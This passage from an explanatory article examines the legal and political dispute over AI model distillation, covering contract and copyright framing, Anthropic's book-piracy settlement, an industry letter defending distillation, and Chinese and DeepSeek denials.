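Where the copiers paid for the model's answers, "breach of contract" describes what they did better than "theft", because the owner keeps its model and its revenue. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat unauthorised recordings of Elvis Presley as stolen goods, because someone who infringes a copyright does not take the work away from its owner. However, paying for the answers does not give the copiers the right to use them in any way they like, just as buying a cinema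 ticket does not give someone the right to record the film.

The most awkward objection for companies that accuse others of distillation is that they built their own models from other people's work. Johnson (2026) notes in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable* that critics and plaintiffs in several lawsuits contend that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took almost all of that material without consent or compensation. In June 2025 a federal judge held that training Claude on books Anthropic had bought was fair use, but that building a library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. If the same distinction applied to model outputs, training on honestly obtained answers would be acceptable apart from any breach of contract, but obtaining them through fraud would not. Anthropic would then have a real grievance, but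 a narrower one than its phrase "distillation attack" implies.

Other American companies worry that the word will be applied to ordinary research. On 24 July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face published a letter urging lawmakers not to confuse legitimate methods with unauthorised data collection, Caixin Global reports. They called distillation essential for evaluating and improving models, and wanted specific legal and commercial remedies for unlawful extraction instead of broad restrictions. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind and Meta releases open models, so both have an interest in the outcome, but the law mostly draws the same distinction they do.

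China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum slander, and in July the state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The companies have mostly stayed silent. Alibaba declined to comment on Anthropic's letter. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, claimed in a July social media post that Moonshot had distilled Fable, but did not explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not reply when Johnson asked about the White House's claim.

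DeepSeek has given the most specific denial, though it concerns an older accusation. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the base model had probably learned from some AI-generated text on the web. The denial does not cover the campaigns against Claude that Anthropic has since described, which concern later models and, according to Anthropic, DeepSeek's own customers.
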